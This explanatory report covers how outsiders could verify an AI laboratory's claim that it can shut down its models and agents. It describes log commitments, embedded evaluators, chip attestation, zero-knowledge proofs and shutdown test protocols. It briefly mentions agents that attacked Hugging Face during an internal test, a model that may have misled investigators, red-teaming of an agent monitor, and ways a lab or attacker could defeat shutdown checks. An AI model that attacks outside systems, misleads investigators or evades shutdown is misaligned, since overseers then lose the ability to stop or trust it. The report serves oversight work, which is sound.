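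Those who read the logs also need the means to get through them. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. In six days on site they could read only a small part themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credit to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The October practices advise having humans verify the key facts and cross-checking the analysis with models from outside the family involved in the incident.

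The hardest question is how much of a log outsiders should see. Logs contain customers' data, details of how a laboratory trains its models, and sometimes credentials that still work. The July message board, for instance, held the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users, so publishing it in full would have exposed them. The National Law Review advises companies to decide before an incident how to reconcile the duty to preserve evidence with their privacy obligations and deletion schedules.

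AI companies and Congress have already clashed over access to logs. According to Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he and dozens of other members asked OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August for more information about their security incidents, including logs. Both companies replied, but neither supplied the logs. A Reuters report based on OpenAI's letter, published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI is building ‘automated shutdown’ capabilities for AI tools*, confirms the omission. On 2 September Casar called both replies insufficient and accused the companies of "unwillingness" to provide what Congress had requested.

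A week later Senator Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) opened his own investigation. He asked for documents by 1 October and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", as CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

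A published report is a poor substitute for a log, because the company chooses what goes into it. But OpenAI did let outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, read the transcripts on its premises. It could redact any non-public information from what they published, and it limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, although their private report to the company had more than a hundred. In return, they could state publicly whether the redactions hid anything important, and they wrote that the redactions did not, except where their report noted it. That statement is better evidence than the company's own assurance, but it still relies on transcripts that OpenAI selected. The first batch had only about 285, and OpenAI supplied a larger set after the investigators pointed out what was missing.

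Casar also complained that Anthropic had not told him how many times in the past year one of its internally deployed models had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment in which it was supposed to work. Anthropic could give that number without revealing any log entries, but outsiders would have little reason to trust it without evidence that the log was complete.

A Merkle tree would let the laboratory reveal the time and type of an action while withholding the text of the command. To do this, the laboratory hashes each part of a log entry separately, with its own random number. Members of Congress could check the revealed parts against the tree's top hash without seeing any credentials or code. An independent reader with access to the full entries could confirm that the withheld parts were secret and not just embarrassing. This works only if the laboratory was already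 publishing top hashes when the events took place. If it publishes the first one after questions arise, it can prove only that nobody has altered the log since then.

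## Proving facts about a system while keeping its code and weights secret

A hash tree lets the laboratory prove a fact about its log without showing the rest of it. Most of the other facts in a shutdown claim do not involve secrets. A verifier can observe with its own equipment that messages stop arriving, suppliers refuse tokens and meters fall to zero. Reading the source code would show what the shutdown software should do, but not whether the rented site runs the same version or whether the stop command reaches every machine there.

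The hard part is proving that the machines and models in the test are the ones in real use. The example laboratory could keep 500 servers for demonstrations, with a small model and a shutdown tool built for the tests. When the verifier picked server 11,204, the staff would connect the verifier to one of the 500 instead. Every test would succeed without anyone trying to stop the other 19,500 servers. To rule this out, the verifier has to link what it tested to what the laboratory uses every day, and the laboratory will want to protect five kinds of secret while it helps.

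| Secret | Why the laboratory hides it | What could expose it during a shutdown test |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Rivals could copy it, and intruders could search it for weaknesses | An inspector reading the shutdown software |
| Weights | Anyone with a copy and suitable machines can run the model | Saved copies of server memory |
| Network layout | It shows an attacker where to aim | Cable inspections, lists of addresses |
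| Capacity | It shows rivals how much the laboratory can train and serve | Power meters, counts of servers |
| Customers | Contracts and privacy law protect them | Log entries, traffic volumes |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Leaking weights would do more harm than leaking a figure for computing capacity, because nobody can take the weights back. The capacity figure goes out of date within months, and a rival can estimate it from the size of the buildings.

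### Watching from outside

The cheapest method requires no inside information. For some weeks before the demonstration, the verifier holds ordinary customer accounts under names the laboratory does not recognise, and sends questions through both these accounts and the declared endpoints. When the shutdown takes place at noon, both should stop responding. If only the declared endpoints stop, the laboratory has shut down a copy of its service and left the real one running.

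This proves that the service customers use has stopped. It reveals almost nothing beyond what a paying customer could find out, and the verifier has to trust only its own instruments. But the verifier can't be sure which model it was talking to before noon. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out that a provider could route a request to a cheaper model and the reply would still seem competent.

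The method also misses training runs and agents used inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were running in an internal test, so no customer account would have led to them.

### Inspectors inside the laboratory

A verifier can instead send inspectors to the laboratory. The two sides agree on a scope, the inspectors accept a duty of confidentiality and work on the premises, and the laboratory checks their report for secrets before they publish it. To test a shutdown claim, the inspectors could read the stop software, look up randomly chosen servers in the orchestrator's live records, watch engineers carry out the shutdown order, and ask them what usually goes wrong. No other method can prove as much, but the inspectors learn secrets, and everyone else has to trust their report.

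Anthropic and OpenAI both promised access of this kind in September 2026, as "embedded" evaluation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them employee-level access. As of 5 October, both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and the talks covered having laboratory staff watch evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

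Ten days later Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that went much further. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, which is the design of the network that uses the weights. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions.

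Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, needs approval to publish. Accenture, a consultancy, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

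OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, model checkpoints and monitoring systems, though what each assessor receives depends on its task. Apollo has six people on site for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

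The conditions are stricter than the word "employee" suggests. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story reposted by HeadTopics, the founder of a safety research group objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that assessors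 can ask to speak to other employees.

By December these arrangements had produced little that bears on shutdown. METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment and on automated research. It also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents and found several new weaknesses. That work is relevant because OpenAI's monitor raises the alerts that lead to a pause. But no published assignment calls for testing whether either company can shut its systems down.

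An inspector with that assignment could work without the model architecture, which Anthropic withholds, because ending a process works the same way whatever the process computes. Limits on interviews would hinder the inspection more. In the example laboratory, the best evidence might come from an engineer who knows that the stop command has not reached the rented site for eight months, and the company could leave that engineer off the approved list.

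### Committing to a configuration first

A laboratory can still change its account after outside observation or a guided visit. If the meters show 40 servers still working at ten past twelve, the laboratory could claim that those machines were never part of the declared system. A commitment made before the demonstration prevents this. The laboratory records its full configuration, with one entry for each server giving its serial number, position, model and software version, then builds a hash tree over the entries and publishes the top hash.

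The verifier then chooses unpredictably which entries the laboratory has to open, for example by rolling dice in front of both sides. Suppose it chooses 200 of the 20,000 entries and sends someone to find those servers. If 1 per cent of the entries are false, it has an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one. The verifier should also choose 200 machines on the floor and ask for their entries. If the laboratory left 40 servers off the list, this check has a 33 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

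The verifier sees only the opened entries. The length of each proof hints at the laboratory's capacity, since a tree that needs 15 hashes holds between 16,385 and 32,768 entries, but the laboratory can pad the list with blanks. Because the commitment fixes what the laboratory claimed, nobody has to trust it not to change the list later. The claim can still be false, however, so someone has to compare it with the machines. An inspector looking at a server can read its serial number but not the software it has loaded.

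### Statements signed by chips

Remote attestation lets an outsider check what software a machine is running without having to trust the laboratory's account. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each processor and publishes a certificate for that key. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software as it loads, and on request it signs a statement containing the hash. The outsider can then check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

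Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that hides what runs in it from the rest of the machine. Its data stay encrypted in memory, so even the operating system cannot read them. At the rented site, this would hide the weights from both the cloud company's software and the verifier.

Here is how the example laboratory could use it, assuming for simplicity that every server runs the same model:

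1. On Monday the laboratory publishes two hashes, one of the model's weights and one of the shutdown software that sits on each server and carries out the stop command.
2. On Tuesday the verifier draws 200 servers by lot and sends each of them a different random number.
3. Each server's processor signs a statement containing the random number and the hash of the shutdown software. That software has hashed the weights, and the signed statement includes this result too.
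4. The verifier checks the 200 signatures and compares the hashes with Monday's.

Without the random number, the laboratory could record a good statement in March and replay it in December. If all 200 statements match, the verifier knows that the sampled servers hold the committed model and the committed shutdown software, although it has seen only 64 bytes derived from them. The verifier can then order the shutdown, confident that the software was not written just for the test.

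The match is useful before the shutdown order and after the restart. It can't show that a server is off, because a server without power and a running server that doesn't respond to the request both return no signature.

### What defeats the match

A laboratory can produce correct signed statements from 200 servers and still have untested servers. If 40 forgotten servers are on no list, for example, the verifier will never select them, and older machines may have processors that cannot attest at all. A dishonest laboratory could also keep its attested servers idle and do the work on others. The verifier should therefore choose whole rows on the data-center floor, require every machine in them to sign, and treat any machine that cannot sign as unexplained.

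Another weakness is that anyone who extracts a chip's key can use it to sign false statements about any software. Extracting a key generally takes physical access, which the laboratory or its landlord has to every machine. Someone inventing many servers would need many keys, because each certificate belongs to one chip and the verifier would notice the same chip signing twice. But the signature doesn't show where the chip is, so a genuine chip in another building can sign for server 11,204 unless an inspector has matched chip to machine.

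The most likely failure may also be the least technical, which is that the shutdown software displays "all processes ended" and does nothing else. In that case, 200 servers would still produce valid attestations of its hash. Matching hashes prove only that two programs are the same, so someone must have examined one of them. An inspector could read the source code on the laboratory's premises, compile it there and compute the hash of the result. If it matches the published hash, the inspector can vouch for the software and the chips' attestations can show where it runs, without the code leaving the building. This works only if compiling the same source always produces exactly the same program, which takes some care to arrange.

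The hash of the weights has a similar limit, in that it identifies the model but doesn't show what the model does. Changing one weight out of hundreds of billions also gives a different hash, even if the model behaves the same, so a laboratory that updates its model every week has to publish a new commitment each time.

### KNOX

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) combines attestation with a record of what an agent does. It is intended for the regulatory sandboxes that the EU's AI Act requires, which are controlled environments for testing AI systems before release. A planning model turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls. A monitor inside the protected area compares each action with the list, blocks any that differ, and adds the action and the verdict to a hash chain. One signed statement from the processor covers the final hash, so several regulators can check the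 record separately. They can also use the hash of the weights to check whether the company used the model it claims, without receiving the weights.

KNOX's monitor can stop an agent on a timeout, a resource limit or an outside signal, and the stop then appears in the signed record. But if an operator kills the process from outside, everything in memory is lost, including any unfinished attestations. An unsigned part of the record remains, which a regulator can check for consistency but cannot trace to the hardware. KNOX therefore gives weaker evidence for a forced stop, on which a shutdown claim depends, than for an orderly one.

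Duddu and colleagues ran KNOX, a research prototype, on Intel processors and Nvidia's H100, with open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and 40 simulated services that returned placeholder replies. The monitor made the right decision in every test of the stop rule, as one would expect of a fixed rule. A second rule uses a language model to judge whether an action is lawful, and with one of the three agents the monitor blocked only 82 per cent of the violations.

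Making and signing the records added less than 1 per cent to the running time. This is in addition to the slowdown from the protected area itself, which was below 7 per cent in earlier benchmarks. Nobody has published such figures for KNOX on a frontier model spread over many machines.

The security claims also exclude attacks by anyone with physical access. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge recent attacks that leak secrets through equipment inserted on the memory connection, and say KNOX's guarantees would apply once manufacturers have defended against them. They also warn that timing can reveal what an agent is doing. A regulator testing an honest company can probably accept the exclusion of physical attacks, but a verifier who suspects the laboratory is worried that the laboratory itself will carry them out.

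### Hardware built for verification

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes adding two parts to AI chips. A guarantee processor would monitor how the chip is used and check this against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect it from tampering. To verify only past use, the enclosure would just need to ensure that tampering leaves traces. To guarantee that future use follows the rules, it would have to disable the chip permanently before an attacker could get around them. The designs would be open so that both sides could look for back doors.

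One variant particularly suited to shutdown would change the firmware, the low-level software on the chip, so that the chip needs periodic authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep working. If each authorisation lasted an hour and the regulator stopped issuing them at noon, every chip with that firmware would stop by one o'clock, including those in the 40 forgotten servers. However, the regulator could then stop the chips on its own, and a fault in its authorisation system could halt a healthy service. Someone with physical access to the machine could also bypass the firmware's protection. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that disturbs the chip's voltage at the instant it checks the firmware's signature, so that it accepts a forged version.

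None of this exists as a finished product. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power, and two companies working on software versions. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they roughly estimate that chips with built-in parts would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones after a manufacturer starts work. If work started in December 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Parts added to existing chips would be quicker to deploy but easier to detach. The proposal's guesses of the extra cost that developers might tolerate range from 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances to 20 per cent with high-level political support. These figures are targets for the designers, not estimates of what the finished hardware would cost.

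### Zero-knowledge proofs

All attestation relies on a chip maker, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, someone who can tell two wines apart by smell can prove it to a doubter who can't, without explaining how. The doubter pours the wines into identical glasses, either swaps them behind his back or doesn't, and asks whether he did. Someone guessing would be right half the time and would have about a one in a million chance of getting 20 rounds right, so 20 correct answers convince the doubter without teaching him to tell the wines apart.

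Cryptographers require three things of such a proof. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, a cheat can almost never convince it of a false one, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true. To apply this to a model, let C be the laboratory's commitment to its weights, x a question, y the reply and F the model's architecture. The laboratory proves that

there are weights w such that C is a commitment to w, and F(w, x) = y.

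The laboratory turns the whole calculation into a very long list of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. The verifier checks the proof against C, x and y without seeing w.

Anthropic and several partners released a prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026 and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security, one H100 processor can prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary 24-thread processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model.

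A verifier could use such proofs before a shutdown to confirm that a declared endpoint serves the committed model. Generating proofs for 1,000 full-length questions would take one H100 about 2.6 hours, and checking them one after another would take 4.7 hours. Proving all of a laboratory's traffic would take far too much processor time, because a proof takes about 72 times as much as the ordinary calculation, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. Proving one request in a thousand would add around 7 per cent to the ordinary processor time.

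Spot checks on real traffic are also difficult because FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks its highest-scoring token, while commercial services generally use other arithmetic and add some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version at every position. A laboratory would therefore have to serve customers the provable version to be able to prove their replies afterwards, though the mismatches don't suggest that anyone had swapped the model. The code is also an unmaintained research release, and Anthropic has announced no plan to build it into its commercial services.

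The proof leaks a modest amount of information. It hides the weights but not the architecture, which Anthropic keeps secret even from METR. Anthropic warns that the time taken to produce a proof might also reveal something about the weights. The verifier must trust the checking software. The team wrote formal proofs about a slow version of this software but not about the fast version, though the two versions agreed on every test.

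The main limit for proving a shutdown is that the proof covers only the claim that certain weights turn x into y. It doesn't show where the calculation took place, how many other machines hold the same weights or what they are doing. After a claimed shutdown, a valid proof for a new question would show that somebody is still running the model. The laboratory cannot prove in the same way that nobody is running it, because that is a claim about every machine in the world and not the result of any calculation the laboratory could perform.

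A zero-knowledge proof can show that something is absent from a fixed set of data. For example, the laboratory could prove that none of the million entries in its committed log records an agent's action after 12:05, without revealing any of them. The proof cannot show that the log contains every action, because that depends on events outside the data. To check this, the verifier needs planted events and outside records.

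### What warhead inspectors worked out

Arms control experts have faced a similar problem for decades. A treaty may require a state to dismantle nuclear warheads, and inspectors have to confirm that the object in a container is a warhead without learning how to build one. One solution is an information barrier, a closed box in which a detector measures the object's radiation and a computer compares the result with the expected one. The inspectors see only a green or a red light. Neither side can easily trust a box built by the other, because the host could add a hidden switch that always turns the light green, and the inspectors could make the box secretly store the measurements.

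Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way round this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). They would send neutrons through the object towards detectors that the host has preloaded with its own counts. Suppose 1,000 neutrons would reach each detector if nothing were in the way. A real warhead lets 300 through to one detector and 620 to another, so the host preloads these with 700 and 380. After the exposure, every detector shows 1,000, give or take random variation, so the counts reveal nothing about the design. A fake that lets 400 through to the first detector produces a count of 1,100 there.

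The host could try to cheat by preloading the detectors to match a fake warhead. To guard against this, the inspectors test both the warhead in question and a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and they randomly assign a preloaded set of detectors to each. A set prepared for the fake has a one in two chance of being used on the genuine warhead, where the mismatch would show in the image. If the host tries this five times with fresh detectors, the chance of escaping detection every time is one in 32. Glaser and his colleagues tested the protocol in computer simulations, and a later experiment applied it to metal cubes.

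The random choice carries over directly, since in the sampling and attestation checks the laboratory also commits first and the verifier chooses afterwards. The blank picture carries over even better, because a complete shutdown produces one naturally. Once the power is off and the lines are cut, the meters should read zero however large the laboratory is. If the earlier readings are kept hidden, as they would be behind an information barrier, a successful demonstration reveals very little, and the laboratory exposes more only if the demonstration fails. As a positive control for a power meter, the verifier can connect a heater of known wattage to the line, which reveals nothing about the servers.

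Much else about warhead verification does not carry over to AI. A warhead contains material that is scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can seal it and confirm a year later that it is unchanged. Anyone with access to weights can copy them within minutes, and the copy has the same hash as the original. A server can attest to one program and start another minutes later. Two genuine warheads can also differ slightly and still pass the neutron test, but two files must be identical for their hashes to match. Neither field has a protocol for finding what the other side has not declared.

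### A regulator at home and a rival abroad

A domestic regulator can compel testimony, fine a company that lies and question the cloud company that owns the building, none of which cryptography can do. Petrie and Aarne note that trusted intermediaries, such as cloud providers, could do some of the verification in domestic regulation. Such a regulator would naturally rely on inspectors on the premises, backed by a published commitment and by attestation wherever the machines support it. It can accept the chip maker's word and has little need for zero-knowledge proofs. Its money is better spent on choosing and paying the inspectors itself, since the arrangements of 2026 leave that mostly to the laboratories.

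Most of these methods do not work between rival states. Petrie and Aarne observe that there may be no one whom all parties to an international agreement would trust with such deep visibility into their AI programmes. An inspector from the other side may report to an intelligence service, and a drawing of the network would help a saboteur. No court can punish a false declaration. Attestation is also doubtful, because the chipmaker is subject to one government, which could order it to sign false statements or hand over keys. Open hardware that both sides have audited would help, but it does not exist yet.

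Rival states would therefore have to rely mainly on physical measurements that reveal little, using meters simple enough for both to take apart. Each side could build a batch of meters, and the other could dismantle a random sample before the rest went into use. Such meters cannot identify which model was running. The two states can avoid that problem by agreeing to switch off an entire building, which stops every model in it. This would interrupt service to all the building's customers, and it would not test whether the laboratory could stop one dangerous model while keeping the others running.

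## Test conditions that make a shutdown demonstration meaningful

Suppose the example laboratory invites a verifier to its largest site at 4 a.m. on a Sunday. It has moved its customers to the other two sites, paused its training runs and put its ten best engineers on shift. The verifier gives the order, and everything stops in 40 seconds.

Passing a shutdown test is useful evidence only if a faulty shutdown procedure would probably have failed under the same conditions. Even with accurate measurements, the verifier learns little if the engineers knew when the order would come, the network was quiet, no agent was in the middle of a task, and the orchestrator had nothing to restart. A real order might come on a working afternoon when half of those engineers are on holiday.

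Before a demonstration, the two sides therefore need to agree on its scope, timing, load, faults, measurements and pass criteria. Each of these test conditions prevents a particular kind of false pass, in which a laboratory passes the test with a shutdown that would fail in an emergency.

### What both sides have to agree

| Condition | What they fix | False pass it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Declared system | The list of sites, machines, models, agents and credentials, with a published hash | The laboratory stops a small copy that it built for the test |
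| Random moment | A window of, say, 30 days in which the verifier draws the minute | Staff end the awkward jobs the night before |
| Real load | The lowest share of servers that must be busy | Commands arrive in time only because the network is quiet |
| Many agents | How many agents must be working together when the order comes | Each agent stops when tested alone, but in a group another takes over its task |
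| Injected faults | Which failures the verifier may cause | The stop works only while a particular site, person or screen is available |
| Source of the order | Who may give it and how staff check it | The engineer who wrote the shutdown software starts it himself |
| Time limits | One for each of the four actions | The network stays open for 59 minutes of a one-hour shutdown |
| Pass criteria | The reading on each instrument that counts as a pass | Someone explains away a bad reading afterwards |
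| Failures and retests | Who publishes a failure and what the laboratory must repeat | The laboratory reports only the attempt that worked |

The verifier can keep the time of the test secret by drawing it with dice and publishing only a hash of it beforehand. Afterwards it can prove that it didn't wait for the laboratory's worst hour. As with the log entries, it has to add a long random number before hashing, because a 30-day window has only 43,200 minutes and the laboratory could otherwise hash each one until it found the match. Inspectors who arrive at all three sites on the morning of the test would also give the time away, so they should visit on several other days too.

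Load matters because some steps take longer when there is more to stop. If each of the 1,000 agents holds 20 credentials and the laboratory's issuer can cancel 50 a second, cancelling all 20,000 takes 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. A test with ten agents would finish in four seconds and would not reveal this delay.

The verifier should start with a run that has no faults, or it will struggle to explain a failure. It can then make one site unreachable, send key staff home or take down the monitoring. The October practices ask operators to have a shutdown policy for monitor outages, as The Vanguard USA reports, so staff who pause the agents when monitoring fails are doing the right thing, and the verifier should time the pause. A power failure is another possible fault. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points to two recent events in which data centres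 lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. The servers would probably keep running during a test too, and the laboratory would have to show that it can still stop them.

The shutdown order should go to whoever is on duty. At another time in the window, the verifier should also send a forged order, with an observer beside the duty officer to keep it from taking effect. The forged order tests whether staff would shut the system down for anyone who asks, which would let an attacker use the switch too.

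An opinion article in Eurasia Review argues that no single time limit proves control, and that each deployment needs a limit that fits its own hazards. In its example, copying a terabyte of weights out of a site takes about 13 minutes, so disconnection has to take much less. A one-hour limit for revocation would be pointless, because the tokens last only 60 minutes and would expire by then if the laboratory simply stopped renewing them. To meet a ten-minute limit, the laboratory would have to issue shorter-lived tokens or get its suppliers to check each token with the issuer.

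The pass criteria should also cover missing readings. The same article distinguishes evidence that control has failed from missing or unreliable evidence, which leaves control unverified. If a meter breaks during the test, the result for its row is therefore "unverified", and the verifier has to measure that row again.

Both sides should count every attempt. A laboratory whose shutdown works only half the time has an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one success in three tries, and if it can keep failures private, it will show the verifier only the success. After a failure, the laboratory should publish the cause, fix it and repeat the whole test at a new random moment, because a fix can break something else. A pass also goes out of date when the system changes. Eurasia Review's list of changes that should trigger a reassessment includes a new model, an added tool, a wider permission and a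 change in how agents delegate work.

### A precedent between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated test conditions of this kind. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it took 16 years to enter into force, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. The Soviets preferred to measure seismic waves from a distance, while the Americans wanted to bury a cable close to the explosive. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion.

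In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods on one explosion at each side's test site, in Nevada on 17 August and near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. They had agreed on the arrangements in writing beforehand, including a planned size of 100 to 150 kilotons. A much smaller explosion would have shown little about how well the methods worked near the limit, just as stopping an idle data centre shows little about stopping a busy one. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

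The experiment tested the measuring methods, not anyone's compliance. Both governments knew the dates, and neither was trying to hide an explosion. Rival states could begin with a similar trial for AI. Each would switch off a building whose power draw both sides already know, while both sides read the meters. They could then argue about the instruments before anything depended on the result.

### A full protocol for the example laboratory

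This protocol stops all 20,000 servers. Before the window opens, the verifier installs traffic meters on every line and power meters on all 1,000 rows, including any not on the laboratory's list. The laboratory starts 1,000 test agents on randomly chosen servers and issues test credentials for the verifier's 30 services. Each site also has an inner receiver on the machines' side of the cut.

Disconnection must be complete within 5 minutes of the shutdown order, revocation within 10, termination within 30 and the logs within 60. The management network, the log server and the line to that server are exempt until the end. At least 80 per cent of the servers must be busy when the order comes; otherwise, the verifier draws another time.

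| Minute | What happens | What the verifier measures |
|---|---|---|
| −60 to 0 | The laboratory works as usual, without knowing that the test is near. | Positive controls: messages reach every receiver, test credentials work, endpoints answer and the row meters show normal load. |
| 0 | The verifier hands a signed order to the duty officer, sends the shift leader home and turns off the monitoring screens. | The clock starts, and the verifier notes each test agent's latest message number. |
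| 1 | The duty officer checks the order by calling an agreed number. The laboratory publishes its current top hash. | The time at which the hash arrives. |
| 2 | Engineers revoke the credentials and disable schedules and triggers. | The verifier keeps presenting every test credential once a second. |
| 3 | Engineers cut the internet and private lines. | The last message number to get out on each channel. |
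| 5 | **Limit for disconnection.** | No message has got out with a number more than 300 above the one at minute 0. The inner receivers still get messages. Meters on the cut lines read zero. |
| 6 | Engineers freeze the agents, and each server saves its agent's memory to its own disk. | The inner receivers stop getting messages. |
| 8 | The verifier cuts the management connection to the rented site. | How long the engineers take to notice. |
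| 10 | **Limit for revocation.** | All 30 services refuse every revoked credential, and open sessions have closed. Credentials outside the order still work. |
| 12 | Engineers set the orchestrator's targets to zero, end all processes at their own two sites and switch the servers off. They telephone the cloud company, whose staff switch off the rented rows. | Power falls row by row. Queries from inside each site go unanswered. |
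| 30 | **Limit for termination.** | Every row meter reads below 2 kilowatts. One busy server would add 10. |
| 45 | Engineers search the log for unfinished business and find an order that the verifier, playing a supplier, will release at minute 60. | The request to cancel arrives in time. |
| 60 | **Limit for the logs.** The laboratory publishes its final top hash and closes the last paths. | The verifier reveals the codes of 300 planted events, and the laboratory produces all 300 entries with their proofs. |
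| 90 | The laboratory restores power while the order remains in force. | Each row settles at about 40 kilowatts, the draw of 20 idle servers, and no planted task runs. |
| 120 | The laboratory reconnects the issuer and opens the saved memory. | The revoked credentials still fail. The random numbers that the test agents held in memory are there. |
| 180 | The verifier lifts the order for all but 20 rows. | Those 400 servers stay under the order for eight days, so that the nightly and weekly jobs come due. |

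The laboratory passes only if it meets every criterion. In the running example, it would fail at minute 30 because the two forgotten rows would each still be drawing 200 kilowatts. It would also fail if the cloud company took half an hour to answer the phone, a delay that no test at the laboratory's own sites would reveal.

### How many successes are enough

Suppose each shutdown works with probability R and the outcomes are independent. The chance that n shutdowns in a row all work is then Rⁿ. To have 95 per cent confidence that the reliability is at least R, the verifier needs enough successes that a less reliable system would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing them:

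Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln R.

| Reliability to show | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Both sides have to agree before testing on how many failures the plan allows. If the laboratory has a failure and can then switch to a plan that allows one, the confidence is lower than 95 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, a single successful demonstration shows only that reliability is above 5 per cent. At one full shutdown a year, showing reliability above 90 per cent would take 29 years without a failure.

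The formula also applies to servers. If 200 of the 20,000 servers (1 per cent) are still running after a shutdown, a random check of 299 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The same check has a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 40 forgotten servers. If only one server is still running, the chance is 299 in 20,000, or 1.5 per cent, and the verifier would have to check 19,000 servers to reach 95 per cent. One server may be enough to run a copy of a model, so the protocol puts a meter on every row.

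The result for servers holds even if they all run the same software, because the verifier's random draw makes the sample fair. Repeated drills don't have this protection. Suppose a bug stops the shutdown commands from going out whenever a site is unreachable. 299 drills with all the sites connected will succeed, and the next one with a site missing will fail. A verifier that gave such a bug a one in ten chance beforehand should still do so after the 299 successes, because none of them could have exposed it.

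A verifier therefore learns more from 30 drills that differ in load, fault, shift, site and software version than from 299 identical ones, because it sees the shutdown work in 30 different situations. It can't, however, use those 30 drills to claim 95 per cent confidence.

### Hidden faults and how often to look for them

Emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants and refineries can sit unused for years. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes such systems, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous, as widespread and standardised in industrial safety. A shutdown valve that has rusted open looks like a working one until somebody tries to close it. Plant engineers therefore run proof tests, operating the safety system at regular intervals to find faults that would otherwise stay hidden.

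Let λ be the rate at which hidden failures appear and T the time between tests. If λT is small, it is roughly the chance that a failure appears between two tests. On average the failure appears halfway through the interval and remains until the next test, so it is present for half of T. The average probability that the system fails when someone needs it is therefore

P ≈ λT / 2.

If a shutdown mechanism has an average of 0.1 hidden failures a year, the average probability that it will not work when needed is 5 per cent with yearly tests and about 0.4 per cent with monthly tests. These figures assume that each test finds every fault and that engineers repair faults at once.

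Shutdown software in a laboratory probably breaks more often than a valve does, because engineers keep changing the systems around it. If it has two hidden failures a year, the probability that it is broken at any given time averages about 8 per cent with monthly tests and 57 per cent with yearly tests. These figures come from the formula 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / λT, where λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests. The simpler approximation, λT/2, also gives 8 per cent for monthly tests, but it gives 100 per cent for yearly tests because it is accurate only when λT is small.

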